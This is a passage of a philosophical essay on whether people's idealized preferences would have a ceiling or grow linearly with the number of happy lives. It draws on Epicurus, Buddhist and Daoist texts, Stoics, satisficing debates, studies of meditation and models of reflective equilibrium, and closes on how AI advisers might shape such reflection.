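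The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why a man who wants a great fortune is never satisfied. He really wants to feel safe, and money can't give him that, so however much he gets, he still feels unsafe and concludes that he needs more. If he saw his mistake, he would stop seeking a fortune, much as Fred would stop asking for box A once he knew the diamond wasn't in it.

Epicurus argues in *Letter to Menoeceus* that nothing is good or bad for someone who isn't aware of anything, and that death ends all awareness. He says that anyone who really understands this stops yearning for immortality and can enjoy a life that ends.

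Epicurus thought that natural wants can be completely satisfied. Once the pain of hunger has gone, more food can vary a person's pleasure but can't increase it. In his view, if ten units a day remove all pain and worry, the eleventh adds nothing, whereas on the bounded curve r/(r + 1) every further unit still adds a little. He even held that unlimited time contains no more pleasure than limited time. The encyclopedia compares this to perfect health, which doesn't become more perfect by lasting longer.

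The Cyrenaics, rivals of the Epicureans, thought that a person without pain was merely in a neutral state, and they recommended acquiring more desires and finding new ways to satisfy them. Epicurus objected that such pleasures depend on first feeling a painful lack. His objection is plausible for drinking when thirsty, but less so for hearing a beautiful song that one wasn't missing.

Epicurus's argument about death also has a gap, because it shows at most that being dead doesn't hurt. Someone with no fear of death could still want another thousand good years because they would be good. To call this desire a mistake, Epicurus has to rely on his claim that more time adds no pleasure, but most people would rather have fifty years of perfect health than one.

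Epicurus's classes of desires are also hard to use for predicting what people would want on reflection. Robitzsch (2021), in *A Functional Reading of the Epicurean Classification of Desires*, argues that the classes have a clear practical point but that it is unclear which desires belong in each. For example, treatment for a painful cancer seems both natural and necessary, but it is not easy to get.

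### Aristotle on mistaking a means for an end

Aristotle thought that people who want unlimited wealth have forgotten what it is for. In the *Politics* (available in translation at the Internet Classics Archive), he defines riches as instruments for running a household or a state. No craft needs tools of unlimited number or size, because the job determines what is useful. A good life likewise determines how much property a family can use.

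Money makes this limit easy to miss. People first bartered for things they needed, then adopted coins because goods were hard to carry, and then learned to make a profit from exchange. Some came to pursue profit for its own sake, so they had no further goal by which to judge when they had enough. Aristotle thought these people cared about living but not about living well. Others want to live well but think this means bodily pleasure, so they want unlimited money to pay for it.

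The argument limits wealth only if the end that wealth serves is limited. Aristotle accepted that people pursue ends without limit, as a doctor seeks as much health as possible and limits only the medicine. A modest amount of medicine is enough for one patient, but a doctor who wanted everyone to be healthy would need far more, and one who wanted ever more healthy people could never have enough. So someone who wants money to help others can accept everything Aristotle wrote about misers and still want more of it.

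### Knowing what is enough, or never finding out

The *Daodejing*, an ancient Chinese text, praises people who know when they have enough. Tiwald's *Well-Being and Daoism* places the desires it discusses on a spectrum. Hunger arises by itself, while a craving for a fashionable gadget comes from contact with new things. Insisting on arugula when lettuce would be just as filling falls in between. The *Daodejing* warns against even such refined tastes, on the grounds that the "five flavors" deaden the palate. The connoisseur's wants become harder to meet, and she gets less from meeting them.

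Comparison is another source of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Laozi, the book's legendary author, the trouble starts when people go from merely noticing that some stones are rare to treating them as better than common ones and competing for them. Someone who sees that this ranking is arbitrary no longer has a reason to compete. This account fits the desire for status particularly well.

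The people of the ideal village in chapter 80 of the Daodejing are content. They have good food and comfortable houses, but they leave labour-saving tools unused and keep records with knotted cords instead of writing. They can hear the dogs and chickens in the next state, yet they grow old and die without ever going there.

Tiwald points out that this is awkward for full-information theories, because learning about other ways to live may create the wrong desires. Anyone who knew enough to make an informed choice of village life would no longer be one of the villagers. The villagers' contentment is therefore weak evidence about idealized preferences. The sage's contentment is better evidence, because the sage knows what other people pursue and sees that it isn't worth pursuing.

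### Craving and the insight that ends it

The Buddha taught that suffering originates in craving for pleasure, for existence and for non-existence, and that it ends when craving ends. This teaching appears in the *Dhammacakkappavattana Sutta* (translated at Access to Insight), which tradition regards as his first sermon.

In another discourse on Access to Insight, the monk Ratthapala asks a king what he would do if a reliable man reported a rich country to the east that his army could conquer. The king says he would conquer and rule it. He gives the same answer about the west, the north, the south and the far side of the ocean. Each conquest would leave him just as eager for the next, as we would expect of someone with a linear want.

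In another sermon on Access to Insight, the Buddha explains how insight removes craving. In answer to his questions, five monks agree that the body is inconstant, that what is inconstant can't give lasting ease, and that it makes no sense to regard such a thing as "mine" or "my self". He then asks the same questions about feelings, perceptions, mental habits and consciousness, which together with the body make up everything they might have taken for a self. Someone who sees this clearly becomes disenchanted, then loses their passion for these things, and is finally free.

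Epicurus wanted people to meet their natural wants by simple means, while the Buddha wanted them to stop craving altogether. The Buddha's argument leaves room for doubt, because a woman may know that a good meal will end and still be right to want it, or to want another tomorrow. Buddhists would answer that she understands the words but lacks the insight. In his first sermon, the Buddha prescribes a path of training that includes right livelihood and right concentration as well as right view. On this account, information alone achieves little, so idealization also has to change a person's attention and character.

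Thinkers in Greece, India and China came to similar conclusions about private wants. This may be because they all lived in societies where most people had no chance of becoming rich, and people often talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have, which the philosopher Jon Elster called "sour grapes" after the fable of the fox. That doesn't explain everyone who took up these teachings. Ratthapala, for example, came from a rich family and turned down his inheritance. But people like him may have been unusually easy to satisfy from the start, just as effective altruists may have been unusually impartial from the start.

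### Wanting nothing for oneself and everything for others

Several of these traditions combine private contentment with concern for everyone. In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva vows to become a buddha in order to free all beings from suffering. The best-known account of the vow is a poem by Shantideva, an Indian monk of about the eighth century. In Wisdom Experience's *The Way of the Bodhisattva* (2025), a translation of the poem, he praises the intention to free "infinite realms of sentient beings". He reasons that if merely wishing to cure someone's headache is admirable, wishing to end all of every being's suffering must be far more so.

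In verses translated by Lotsawa House, he hopes to become a doctor and medicine for the sick, food and drink in times of famine, and an endless treasure for the poor. He gives away his body and everything he owns for this purpose, and adds that letting go of everything is how he will reach nirvana. Giving everything away also frees him from private wants.

Later in the poem, Shantideva argues that suffering has no owner, because there is no self for it to belong to. Any reason a person has to prevent her own suffering is therefore equally a reason to prevent anyone else's. He thus uses the insight that ended private craving in the Buddha's sermon to extend a person's concern to everyone. But someone who accepts that suffering belongs to nobody might instead conclude that her own matters as little to her as a stranger's always has. Shantideva's concern expands less because he denies the self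 than because he assumes that suffering is bad and that we should prevent it.

The Stoics also tried to need little for themselves while caring about many other people. They held that virtue is the only true good and that health and money are merely preferable. Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century AD, pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles, with close family nearest, then more distant relatives, neighbours, fellow citizens and finally the whole human race. He advised drawing the circles inwards, for instance by calling cousins brothers.

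A Stoic can work for all humanity and remain content if she fails. Cicero illustrates this with an archer whose goal is to do everything he can to shoot straight, even though a gust of wind may carry the arrow away. Her contentment is therefore poor evidence that her concern for others is easy to satisfy. She may be content and still use every resource she can get, because using resources well is part of acting virtuously.

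### Is a vow to help all beings a wish for more beings?

Shantideva's vow has an end point. In translations of one verse collected by the Tsadra Foundation, he hopes to sustain the life of all beings, as far as space extends, until they have gone beyond misery. Once nobody suffers, the vow is fulfilled. Creating more beings would not advance it, because they too would need to be freed.

Whether such a wish is satiable depends on how many beings suffer. Suppose it takes one unit of resources to free a being, and a trillion units are available. If eight billion beings suffer, 0.8% of the supply is enough. If ten trillion suffer, the entire supply frees only a tenth of them. Buddhists traditionally believe there are countless beings, so anyone who shared that belief and took the vow literally would want every available resource. She would behave like someone with linear values as long as anybody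 suffered, but unlike that person, she wouldn't want to fill an empty galaxy with happy people.

Shantideva wants more for others than relief from pain. In *Engaging in the Deeds of a Bodhisattva*, another translation of the poem, he wishes the sick "an ocean of happiness and joy" and hopes that the happiness of all beings will never decline. Fulfilling these wishes could take many more resources, but they are wishes for beings who already exist. A Buddhist might welcome more human births, since tradition treats a human life as the best opportunity for awakening, but a human birth gives an existing being a better life and doesn't add a new being. The Buddha described his own release as the end of further births.

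Hierocles's largest circle likewise contains the existing human race, and he asks people to bring its members closer rather than to enlarge it. These traditions therefore support the view that private wants shrink on reflection, and they agree with Singer that concern for others widens. They give much less support to the idea that people would come to want ever more lives to exist. Like the participants in Caviola and colleagues' surveys, they put more weight on ending suffering than on adding happy lives.

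### Modern arguments for settling for enough

Some modern philosophers defend moderation without claiming that unlimited wants rest on an illusion. In "Satisficing Consequentialism" (1984), Michael Slote describes someone who has had a good lunch and turns down a free snack in the afternoon. He would enjoy it, but he feels fine as he is. Slote also imagines a fairy-tale hero who is granted one wish and asks only that he and his family be comfortably well off. Slote thinks both are reasonable, even though they could have more without giving anything up.

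This goes beyond what the economist Herbert Simon meant when he introduced the term "satisficing". Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option because looking for a better one takes time and effort, whereas Slote's turns down a better option that is already available.

Philip Pettit objected that a person who thinks one option better, and would lose nothing by taking it, has no reason to choose the worse one. The objection is stronger when other people's good is at stake. If a rescuer can save ten people as easily as nine, it is hard to see how saving nine could be enough. Ben Bradley, in "Against Satisficing Consequentialism" (2006), argues that standard versions of satisficing consequentialism would let someone go out of her way to make others worse off, as long as the result was still good enough.

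Slote's examples, such as the man who turns down a snack, don't settle whether wants have a limit. If the snack would add nothing to his life, his want for food is already satisfied and he isn't turning down anything better. If it would add something, he hasn't reached a limit and is choosing to go without a further benefit.

In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), Harry Frankfurt applies the idea of enough to justice. He argues that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, but not whether some people have more once everyone does. A person has enough money if it is reasonable for her to be content with what she has. She may recognize that more would improve her life, but she has no active interest in getting it. On his view, too, people can be content before they reach the point where more would no longer benefit them.

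Paula Casal replied in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007) that benefits above the threshold still matter. Suppose everyone in a town has enough, some only just, and the town unexpectedly receives a million dollars. Almost anyone would find it unfair to give it all to the richest resident. Frankfurt's threshold looks plausible as an account of what is most urgent, but less plausible as an account of when more good stops being worth having.

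In her essay "Moral Saints" (1982), Susan Wolf questions whether people would want to be someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Such a person would be too busy feeding the hungry to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve her backhand. Wolf thinks we don't want ourselves or the people we love to be like this, and that this is reasonable because morality is only one standard by which a life can be good. Tyler Alterman's retreat from effective altruism fits her account well.

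In "Saints" (1984), Robert Adams replied that real saints are not much like Wolf's, and that many have been vivid people with passions of their own. A harsher reply is that hungry people might not accept playing the oboe as an excuse for not helping them. Even if Wolf is right, her argument concerns time and attention more than money. A billionaire could pay for a lifetime of novels and oboe lessons and still give away nearly everything. The wish for a rounded life limits how much someone sacrifices, but it doesn't imply a limit on how much good they would like to see done.

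### Would anyone want to live forever?

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that a person's desire to live forever would be self-defeating. "The Makropulos Case" (1973) discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has taken an elixir of life and is 342 years old. She has been 42 for three centuries, and everything bores her. Eventually she refuses another dose and dies.

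Williams thought this was more than bad luck. People keep going because of what he called categorical desires, which give them a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see their children grow up. If a person's character never changes, she will eventually have done everything that someone like her could care about. If it changes enough to prevent this, the person enjoying life in the distant future will have different desires, and it is unclear why she should look forward to that life now.

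John Martin Fischer's "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) argues that many pleasures are repeatable. Some people climb a mountain once to prove they can and never want to again, but few people decide at 50 that they have had enough good meals, music or sex for good. Such pleasures stay fresh if they are spaced out. A person can also change gradually for reasons she endorses at each stage, as most people do between 15 and 60.

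Philosophers are almost evenly split on whether they would choose immortality, so reflection on these arguments has not produced agreement. Even if Williams is right that an endless life would become boring, the limit on how much life people want might be very high. Unlike Epicurus, he thought death was usually bad for people because it cuts off categorical desires they still have. Someone who needed 10,000 years to run out of those desires would want a finite life, but one far longer than any human has had. The boredom he describes is also a risk only for people whose projects run out, and a doctor who lived for her patients would have new patients in every century.

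### What meditation does to wants and to helping

Buddhists claim that training can change what people want, and researchers have started to test this. Kirk Warren Brown, Tim Kasser and colleagues (2009), in "When What One Has Is Enough", found that more mindful people, meaning those more attentive to their present experience, reported a smaller gap between the money they had and the money they wanted. Among people who took a meditation course, those whose mindfulness increased tended to narrow this gap. The researchers did not assign people to the course at random, so something else about the participants may explain the change.

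In a more demanding test, "Meditating for the Planet" (Sonja Geiger and colleagues, 2020) compared people who took a mindfulness course designed around consumption with others on a waiting list. The course did not make participants' consumption more sustainable. If the training had greatly reduced their wants, it would probably have had some effect on their shopping, although people can consume unsustainably without being greedy.

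Some evidence also goes against the idea that these practices loosen people's attachment to themselves. Jochen Gebauer and colleagues (2018) followed yoga students for 15 weeks and meditators for four. Both groups rated themselves more favourably relative to other people after practising than at other times.

In "Death and the Self" (2018), Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues compared Tibetan monks with lay Buddhists, Hindus and Americans. The monks denied most strongly that a person has a lasting self, so the researchers expected them to fear death less and be more generous. Instead, they feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up some of their own remaining life to extend someone else's. Believing the doctrine may be very different from having the insight, as Buddhists themselves insist. But the study shows that monks can accept the Buddha's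 conclusion about the self and still want more life.

The results on helping are more encouraging, at least at first sight. Paul Condon, Gaëlle Desbordes and colleagues (2013) tested 39 people in a laboratory, some of whom had just finished an eight-week meditation course. Each took the last free chair in a waiting room, and then an actor came in on crutches, visibly in pain. Half of the meditators gave up their seat, compared with 16% of people still waiting to take the course. In a later experiment by the same laboratory, 37% of people who had used a meditation app for three weeks gave up their seat, compared with 14% of people who had played brain-training games.

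Both experiments were small. In a 2018 meta-analysis of controlled studies, Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil found moderate gains in compassion and empathy, but no effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection. Compassion rose only when one of the study's authors had taught the meditation, or when the control group had waited instead of doing another activity. Enthusiastic teachers and participants' expectations may therefore account for much of the benefit.

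Meditation can even make people less helpful. Andrew Hafenbrack, Matthew LaPalme and Isabelle Solal (2022) reported eight experiments in "Mindfulness Meditation Reduces Guilt and Prosocial Reparation". In one, people thought about someone they had wronged and then divided an imaginary $100 among a birthday present for that person, a charity and themselves. Those who had just done a breathing meditation felt less guilty and set aside less for the present. Loving-kindness meditation, in which people direct good wishes towards others, did not weaken the wish to make amends in the same way. Someone who thinks she owes an apology would be unlikely to see it as an improvement if meditation calmed her so much that she didn't make it.

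The effects of meditation also seem to depend on how people see themselves. Michael Poulin and colleagues (2021) asked participants to help a charity after a short mindfulness exercise. The exercise made participants more helpful if they saw themselves mainly as connected to others, and less helpful if they saw themselves mainly as independent.

These experiments lasted from minutes to months, while the traditions' claims are about years of practice. The experiments also measured whether people helped, but none varied how many people needed help, so they don't show whether a meditator who gives up her chair for one woman on crutches would care a thousand times as much about a thousand such women.

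## Could the same person reflect their way to either answer?

A woman who spent ten years studying Epicurus might come to want very little. If she spent those years on Yudkowsky's essays instead, she might come to want galaxies full of happy people. If she could reach either result without a mistake of fact or logic, we can't say whether her idealized preferences are satiable without specifying how she reflects.

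### Why idealization needs choices

In his essay on the limits of idealized values, Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot that exists to make paperclips. Its programmers wrote this goal into a particular part of its code, so anyone could look there to see what it valued, however much it later learned. People's values aren't stored in one place like this, so idealization has to turn a tangle of desires, habits and principles into something consistent. Learning more facts helps only up to a point. If a woman can't work out what to want for its own sake from what she knows now, she may still be unable to when she knows everything.

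Idealizing someone's preferences requires choices that the facts don't determine, such as which facts and experiences come first and whether to leave any out. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it can predict that she would be glad to have read it, but she can't tell from this whether it would enlighten or corrupt her.

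She also needs a way to decide what to revise when a principle conflicts with an intuition. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) describes someone who thinks we should maximize average well-being and then meets an argument that eugenics would do so, which strikes her as plainly false. She can ignore the intuition, set the case aside for later, change the principle, or accept a looser fit between the principle and the cases. Any of these can be a step towards reflective equilibrium, where her principles and her judgments about cases agree.

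The person must also choose how much weight to give simplicity. A scientist may prefer simple theories because they have often turned out to be true. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason to prefer simple theories of value if there is no independent truth about value.

It is also unclear how far reflection may take a person from her present self. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. This self can say only that the result is a bit like happiness and probably isn't conscious. Given a choice between creating that world and one full of happy puppies, Carlsmith feels drawn to the puppies. In Yudkowsky's terms, the galaxy-sized self is a long distance from the present one, because Carlsmith can't now understand what it wants.

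Finally, someone has to decide when to stop reflecting. A hundred copies of a person thinking for a billion years might find a mistake that ten copies thinking for a thousand years had missed.

Letting the person make all these choices herself doesn't solve the problem, because she may be as torn about how to reflect as about what to want. Asking her idealized self to choose is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Her approval afterwards is weak evidence that she chose well, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would also approve of the brainwashing.

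### Three beliefs that conflict

Suppose a woman holds three beliefs:

1. Each added happy life is worth as much as the last.
2. Nobody should stake a sure good future on a minute chance of a vaster one.
3. Her preferences should be consistent, which she takes to mean always choosing the option with the highest expected value.

She can choose between a future with 10^16 happy lives for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future with 10^40 happy lives, with nothing otherwise. Her first and third beliefs imply that the gamble is worth 10^28 lives, a trillion times as much as the sure future, but her second implies that she should refuse it.

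Yudkowsky calls self-contradiction of this kind muddle. His example is a person who wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain if he didn't. He distinguishes muddle from spread, which is unpredictability in what someone would want, such as a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. The woman with three beliefs is muddled. She can resolve the muddle in several ways, and if nobody can predict which one she will choose, the result is spread.

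If she drops her second belief, she takes the gamble and has linear values. If she drops her first, she can adopt a curve such as n/(n + s), where n is the number of happy lives and s sets how quickly the curve approaches its ceiling of 1. The table compares linear value with two such curves.

| Value of n happy lives | Sure future | Gamble | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10^16 | 10^28 | Gamble |
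| n/(n + 10^12) | 0.9999 | 10^−12 | Sure future |
| n/(n + 10^27) | 10^−11 | 10^−12 | Sure future |

She refuses the gamble under both the middle curve and the last one. Under the middle curve, the sure future gives her 99.99% of all possible value, so she is almost fully satisfied. Under the last curve, it gives her only a hundred-billionth of what she could want, so in practice she would be insatiable.

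How satiable she is depends on the smallest chance of a vastly better future that she would accept in place of the sure one. If that chance is one in a billion, the sure future provides about a billionth of the value she could ever get, so refusing to bet on minute chances isn't enough to make her satiable. If she would turn down even a 99% chance, the sure future provides at least 99% of that value.

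She could also keep her first two beliefs and drop the third. She would then want every additional life she could get safely, like the doctor who won't toss a coin over her patients' lives.

### What decides which belief goes

The order in which a person meets the arguments could decide which answer she reaches. Suppose she tends to keep what she has accepted and distrust whatever conflicts with it. If she first reads Parfit's point that the welfare of ancient Egyptians can't affect whether to have a child, she may conclude that every life counts the same whatever else exists. When she later hears about the devil who offers a dying person ever longer lives at ever lower odds, she will suspect that her horror comes from being unable to picture such numbers. If she hears about the devil first, she may settle on caution, and then treat Parfit's point as a clever argument for a conclusion she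 already thinks is wrong.

She could avoid this by always giving up the belief she finds least convincing, regardless of which she considered first. But the order in which she considers her beliefs may also affect how convincing each one seems, as it did even for philosophers judging trolley cases.

Teachers choose both the order and the labels. One might present her second belief as a well-known failure to handle small probabilities, and another as good sense that any decent theory has to respect. An AI adviser could influence her in the same way.

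Temperament also matters, because some people will give up a strong intuition for a simple principle and others won't. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, uses a computer model that makes this trade-off explicit. It scores a person's beliefs on how well her theory fits her judgments (weighted 0.55), how systematic the theory is (0.35), and how faithful she has stayed to her starting point (0.10).

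In his trolley example, the simulated person starts out thinking that a bystander may divert a trolley towards one person to save five. She also thinks that nobody may push a man in front of it, or execute an innocent person to stop rioters killing hostages. She ends up with the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else. To reach it, she abandons her judgment about diverting the trolley, which most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey share.

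We can apply the same weights to the woman with three beliefs, using made-up scores. Suppose linear and bounded value would each fit her remaining judgments perfectly, so both score 1 for fit. Linear value is simpler, so it scores 0.9 for system and bounded value scores 0.6. But she started out surest of her belief in caution, so bounded value scores 0.8 for faithfulness and linear value scores 0.5. Linear value then scores higher overall, 0.915 to 0.840. If we swap the weights on system and faithfulness, bounded value scores higher, 0.890 to 0.815.

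Neither set of weights is the correct one. Freivogel chose his because they helped the program reach states that met all his conditions for equilibrium. That is a sensible way to choose weights for a program, but it gives the woman no reason to care less about faithfulness.

Such differences may persist even if people reflect for a long time. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated agents who consider one case at a time, and found that agents reflecting alone tend to diverge even though each reaches an equilibrium. Giving them the same starting principles, similar intuitions and similar ways of handling conflicts limited the divergence but didn't always prevent it. The researchers suspect that real communities reach agreement largely because their members influence one another.

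Freivogel's simulations are more encouraging. He ran 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each with two different starting points. Reflection didn't lead to a unique result, but it increased agreement, and he concludes that the method permits several answers but not just any answer. Both models leave out most of what happens when a person thinks about ethics. Freivogel's arguments, for instance, consist of abstract symbols, so his simulations can't show how often people would disagree about a ceiling on value.

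### Ten metres or a hundred miles

Forethought compares reflection to an at least partly random walk through the space of possible views. People who start at the same point are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Most people have done little moral reflection, so they may share values today only because they have not yet reflected enough to diverge.

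The disagreement about convergence depends on whether reflection pulls people towards the same place. Even a weak pull is enough, so long as it always points there. If two people start together and take one-metre steps in random directions, they are typically about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 1.4 kilometres apart after a million. If each step also takes them 1% of the remaining way to the same fixed point, they are typically only about ten metres apart however long they walk, and where they started soon hardly matters.

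Human nature might pull people who reflect toward the same answer. People everywhere feel pain, love their children and sympathize with others, and Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. But human nature also seems to include both a concern that grows with the number of individuals affected and a willingness to be satisfied with enough. If so, people who reflect will keep facing the same conflict, and they may still resolve it differently.

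People also share many errors, and correcting them should move everyone in the same direction. Forethought accepts that much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes, or from mistakes in reasoning that people would recognize once pointed out. Almost anyone who forgot that 200,000 birds is a hundred times as many as 2,000 would want to be reminded. This is good evidence that reflection makes people more sensitive to scale within ordinary ranges. It is much less clear that someone is making a mistake if they think the second trillion lives would add nothing.

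The strongest pull would come from a moral truth that careful thinkers could discover. Parfit hoped for something like this. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories lead to the same principles. But those theories are mainly about how people should act, and Parfit was still working on how to value additional lives when he died in 2017.

Forethought agrees that convergence is more likely under moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. But it expects the true view to strike most people as strange, even alien, and doubts that they would act on it. If moral beliefs motivate people automatically, some will avoid learning the truth, much as people avoid lectures about charity. If they don't, people could accept the truth and carry on as before. Someone could then have linear beliefs about value but satiable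 preferences. She might even become convinced that every additional life is equally valuable and still want no more of them than before.

Forethought thinks convergence is unlikely under antirealism, the view that there are no such truths. The doubts about objective correctness that usually lead people to antirealism also apply to the claim that there is one correct way to idealize a person, though an antirealist could still insist on it. And if each person reflects in her own way, even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters might disagree about which of countless possible experiences were most pleasant.

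That argument is weaker for satiability than for ethics as a whole. Forethought asks whether people would agree on precisely how to use the universe, since it thinks small differences there could lose most of the value. For satiability, people would only have to agree on whether their value has a low ceiling, and they could do so even if they held many different views.

But today's agreement is weak evidence even on this broader question. Forethought points out that health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any goal, so people with different ultimate values all want more of them. Someone with a low ceiling and someone with linear values would both start by curing diseases and ending poverty, and would disagree only once that was done.

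People may also agree because disagreeing would hurt them. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

### A bargain between two parts of one mind

Some people may have both kinds of want and not be inclined to give up either. We can model such a person as two negotiators, one with linear values and one whose values have a ceiling. Dai noticed that the two negotiators could both gain by making a deal before they know how large the universe is.

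Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain a billion or 10^30 units of resources. Without a deal, each negotiator controls half in either case. The bounded negotiator values r units at r/(r + 1 billion). It values half of the small universe at 1/3 and half of the vast one at almost exactly 1, so its expected value is about 0.67.

Almost all of the linear negotiator's expected value is in the vast universe, so it offers its whole share of the small universe in exchange for all but a trillionth of the vast one. The bounded negotiator values that trillionth, which is still 10^18 units, at almost 1, and all of the small universe at 1/2. The deal raises the bounded negotiator's expected value to 0.75 and doubles the linear negotiator's.

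If the universe turns out to be small, the linear negotiator gets nothing. A person who began with equally strong linear and bounded desires must then act as though she had only the bounded ones. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai applies this to our own universe, whose resources are enormous by human standards but tiny compared with what we can imagine. Someone with linear values might therefore reason that she should have made such a deal and should act as if she had.

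He accepts that she may not be persuaded. Unlike a homeowner who owes an insurance premium even if her house never burns down, this woman never signed a contract. She may also refuse to believe that her prospects are so limited. Dai goes on to discuss whether our actions could affect much larger universes, for example if ours is a simulation running inside one of them. Still, the argument seems to have influenced him. In a comment on *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, he says that bad news often makes him think that at least we aren't in a much bigger or richer universe.

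The deal also depends on when the negotiators learn the size of the universe. Under a full-information theory, both would know it from the start. In the small universe, the linear negotiator would then have nothing to offer and would keep its half. So the same woman, with the same wants and eventually the same knowledge, would act as if she were satiable or insatiable depending on whether the negotiators bargained before or after learning the universe's size.

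### Choosing on behalf of future selves

A person about to spend years reflecting must make decisions now, knowing that her values may change. Pettigrew (2018) studies such decisions in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. One of his characters, Aneri, wants some independence at work and would find police work frustrating. But she knows that police training would probably make her value conformity more, and the job would then suit her well. Another, Fernando, can make a binding promise to give 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to, but expects that once he retires he will want his children to have the money.

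Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. On his view, the self making a decision should use its own beliefs about the facts, but a weighted average of all the selves' values. Suppose Fernando now rates the promise 10 points better than no promise, and his retired self would rate it 6 points worse. If we count only these two selves, he should sign as long as his present self gets more than three eighths of the weight.

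Pettigrew thinks the weight given to each self can depend on how closely the selves are connected, for example through shared memories and values, and on whether one self made sacrifices that benefited another. In a short account, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he says this still permits a wide range of weights. It can be rational to adopt a child one doesn't currently want, because of the weight one gives to the parent one would become.

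The result of averaging a self with linear values and one with a low ceiling depends on how we compare their scales. If the linear self's scale has no upper limit, that self dominates any large decision even with a tiny weight, just as a slight doubt about the ceiling did. The result is different if the selves have equal weights and both scales run from 0 for no resources to 1 for everything available. If a billion units are available and the bounded self values r units at r/(r + 1), the first 99 units provide about half of the combined value, and reaching 99% takes 980 million units. Pettigrew treats the comparison of scales between selves as a serious problem in its own right.

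### Does such a result still have authority?

If a woman's idealized preferences depend on which book she happened to read first, she may wonder why she should follow them. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Dai raises this worry about inferring a person's preferences from a part of the mind whose wants keep changing. The result would depend on when and how someone inferred them, and he thinks "that element of randomness seems wrong".

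Chance doesn't always undermine a preference. A man who loves his home town would have loved another if he had grown up there, but that gives him no reason to love his own less. He doesn't claim, though, that anyone who reflected would share his attachment. A preference about whether to stake humanity's whole future on a gamble affects everyone else, and it is harder to accept that it should depend on the order in which someone did their reading.

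One response is to give authority only to the conclusions that nearly all reasonable ways of reflecting share. The linear and bounded versions of the woman with three beliefs would both rather save ten people than one and prefer a good future to extinction. Carlsmith thinks such partial agreement can show that some choices would be mistakes, even if it leaves others open. But this response doesn't help with the trillion-to-one gamble, because her two versions disagree completely about it.

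Yudkowsky argues that uncertain results of reflection are better grounds for ruling actions out than for requiring them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the same reasoning, the chance that the woman would end up with linear values gives her a reason not to destroy distant galaxies, and a much weaker reason to fill them with people.

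Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit between friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend shouldn't overrule him by appealing to what Fred would want after more thought. Many people would probably claim the same right not to be overruled by their own idealized selves. In an example from Forethought, someone buying their partner a birthday present suspects that after countless years of ethical reflection they would no longer see a reason to favour their partner over anyone else, but few people in that position would cancel the present.

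Carlsmith goes further and denies that any hypothetical self has the final say. When a friend worried that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it. He treats idealized selves as advisers whose opinions are worth hearing, especially while he can still follow their reasoning. But he has to decide which of them to trust, and that choice partly creates his values. He admits that he can't fully explain how the choice would differ from an arbitrary one.

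On this view, the woman with three beliefs can still be wrong about how likely the vaster future is, or about what life there would be like. But if there is no moral truth and she already knows all the relevant facts, nothing she could discover would prove that she had given up the wrong belief.

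## Would reflecting with the help of AI push people towards maximizing?

People who can't decide which of their conflicting beliefs to give up may ask an AI. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) cites Ipsos research that found nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice. If the most popular systems tend to resolve such conflicts the same way, millions of people could come to want similar things without having found better reasons to want them.

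AI could change the outcome of reflection by pointing out inconsistencies people would have missed, by passing on moral leanings from its training, by being persuasive, or by making far more reflection possible than a human life allows.

### Finding inconsistencies and tidying them up

A language model can detect within seconds that someone would pay $3 to save one bird but only $80 to save 200,000. Pointing this out doesn't in itself push her towards wanting more or towards contentment, because she can remove the conflict by offering far more for the 200,000 birds or far less for the one. But an AI adviser will often suggest a solution too, and its suggestions may be skewed towards the tidiest one.

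In the made-up scores for the woman with three beliefs, linear value wins whenever being systematic gets even slightly more weight than faithfulness to her starting point. An adviser who weighted them this way could turn a cautious person into a maximizer without telling her anything false.

However, the result depends on what the person believed at the start. Epicurus's theory is also very tidy, and someone who already thought that pleasure is just the absence of pain might end up wanting less by making her views tidier.

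Developers can also train models to distrust tidy theories. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to take moral intuitions seriously as evidence even when they are hard to justify systematically, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared norms as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. A model that followed this guidance would be slow to talk people out of their reluctance to risk a good future for a tiny chance of a much bigger one. But the constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, which is weaker evidence than tests of how they do behave.

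### What models answer about strangers and about harm

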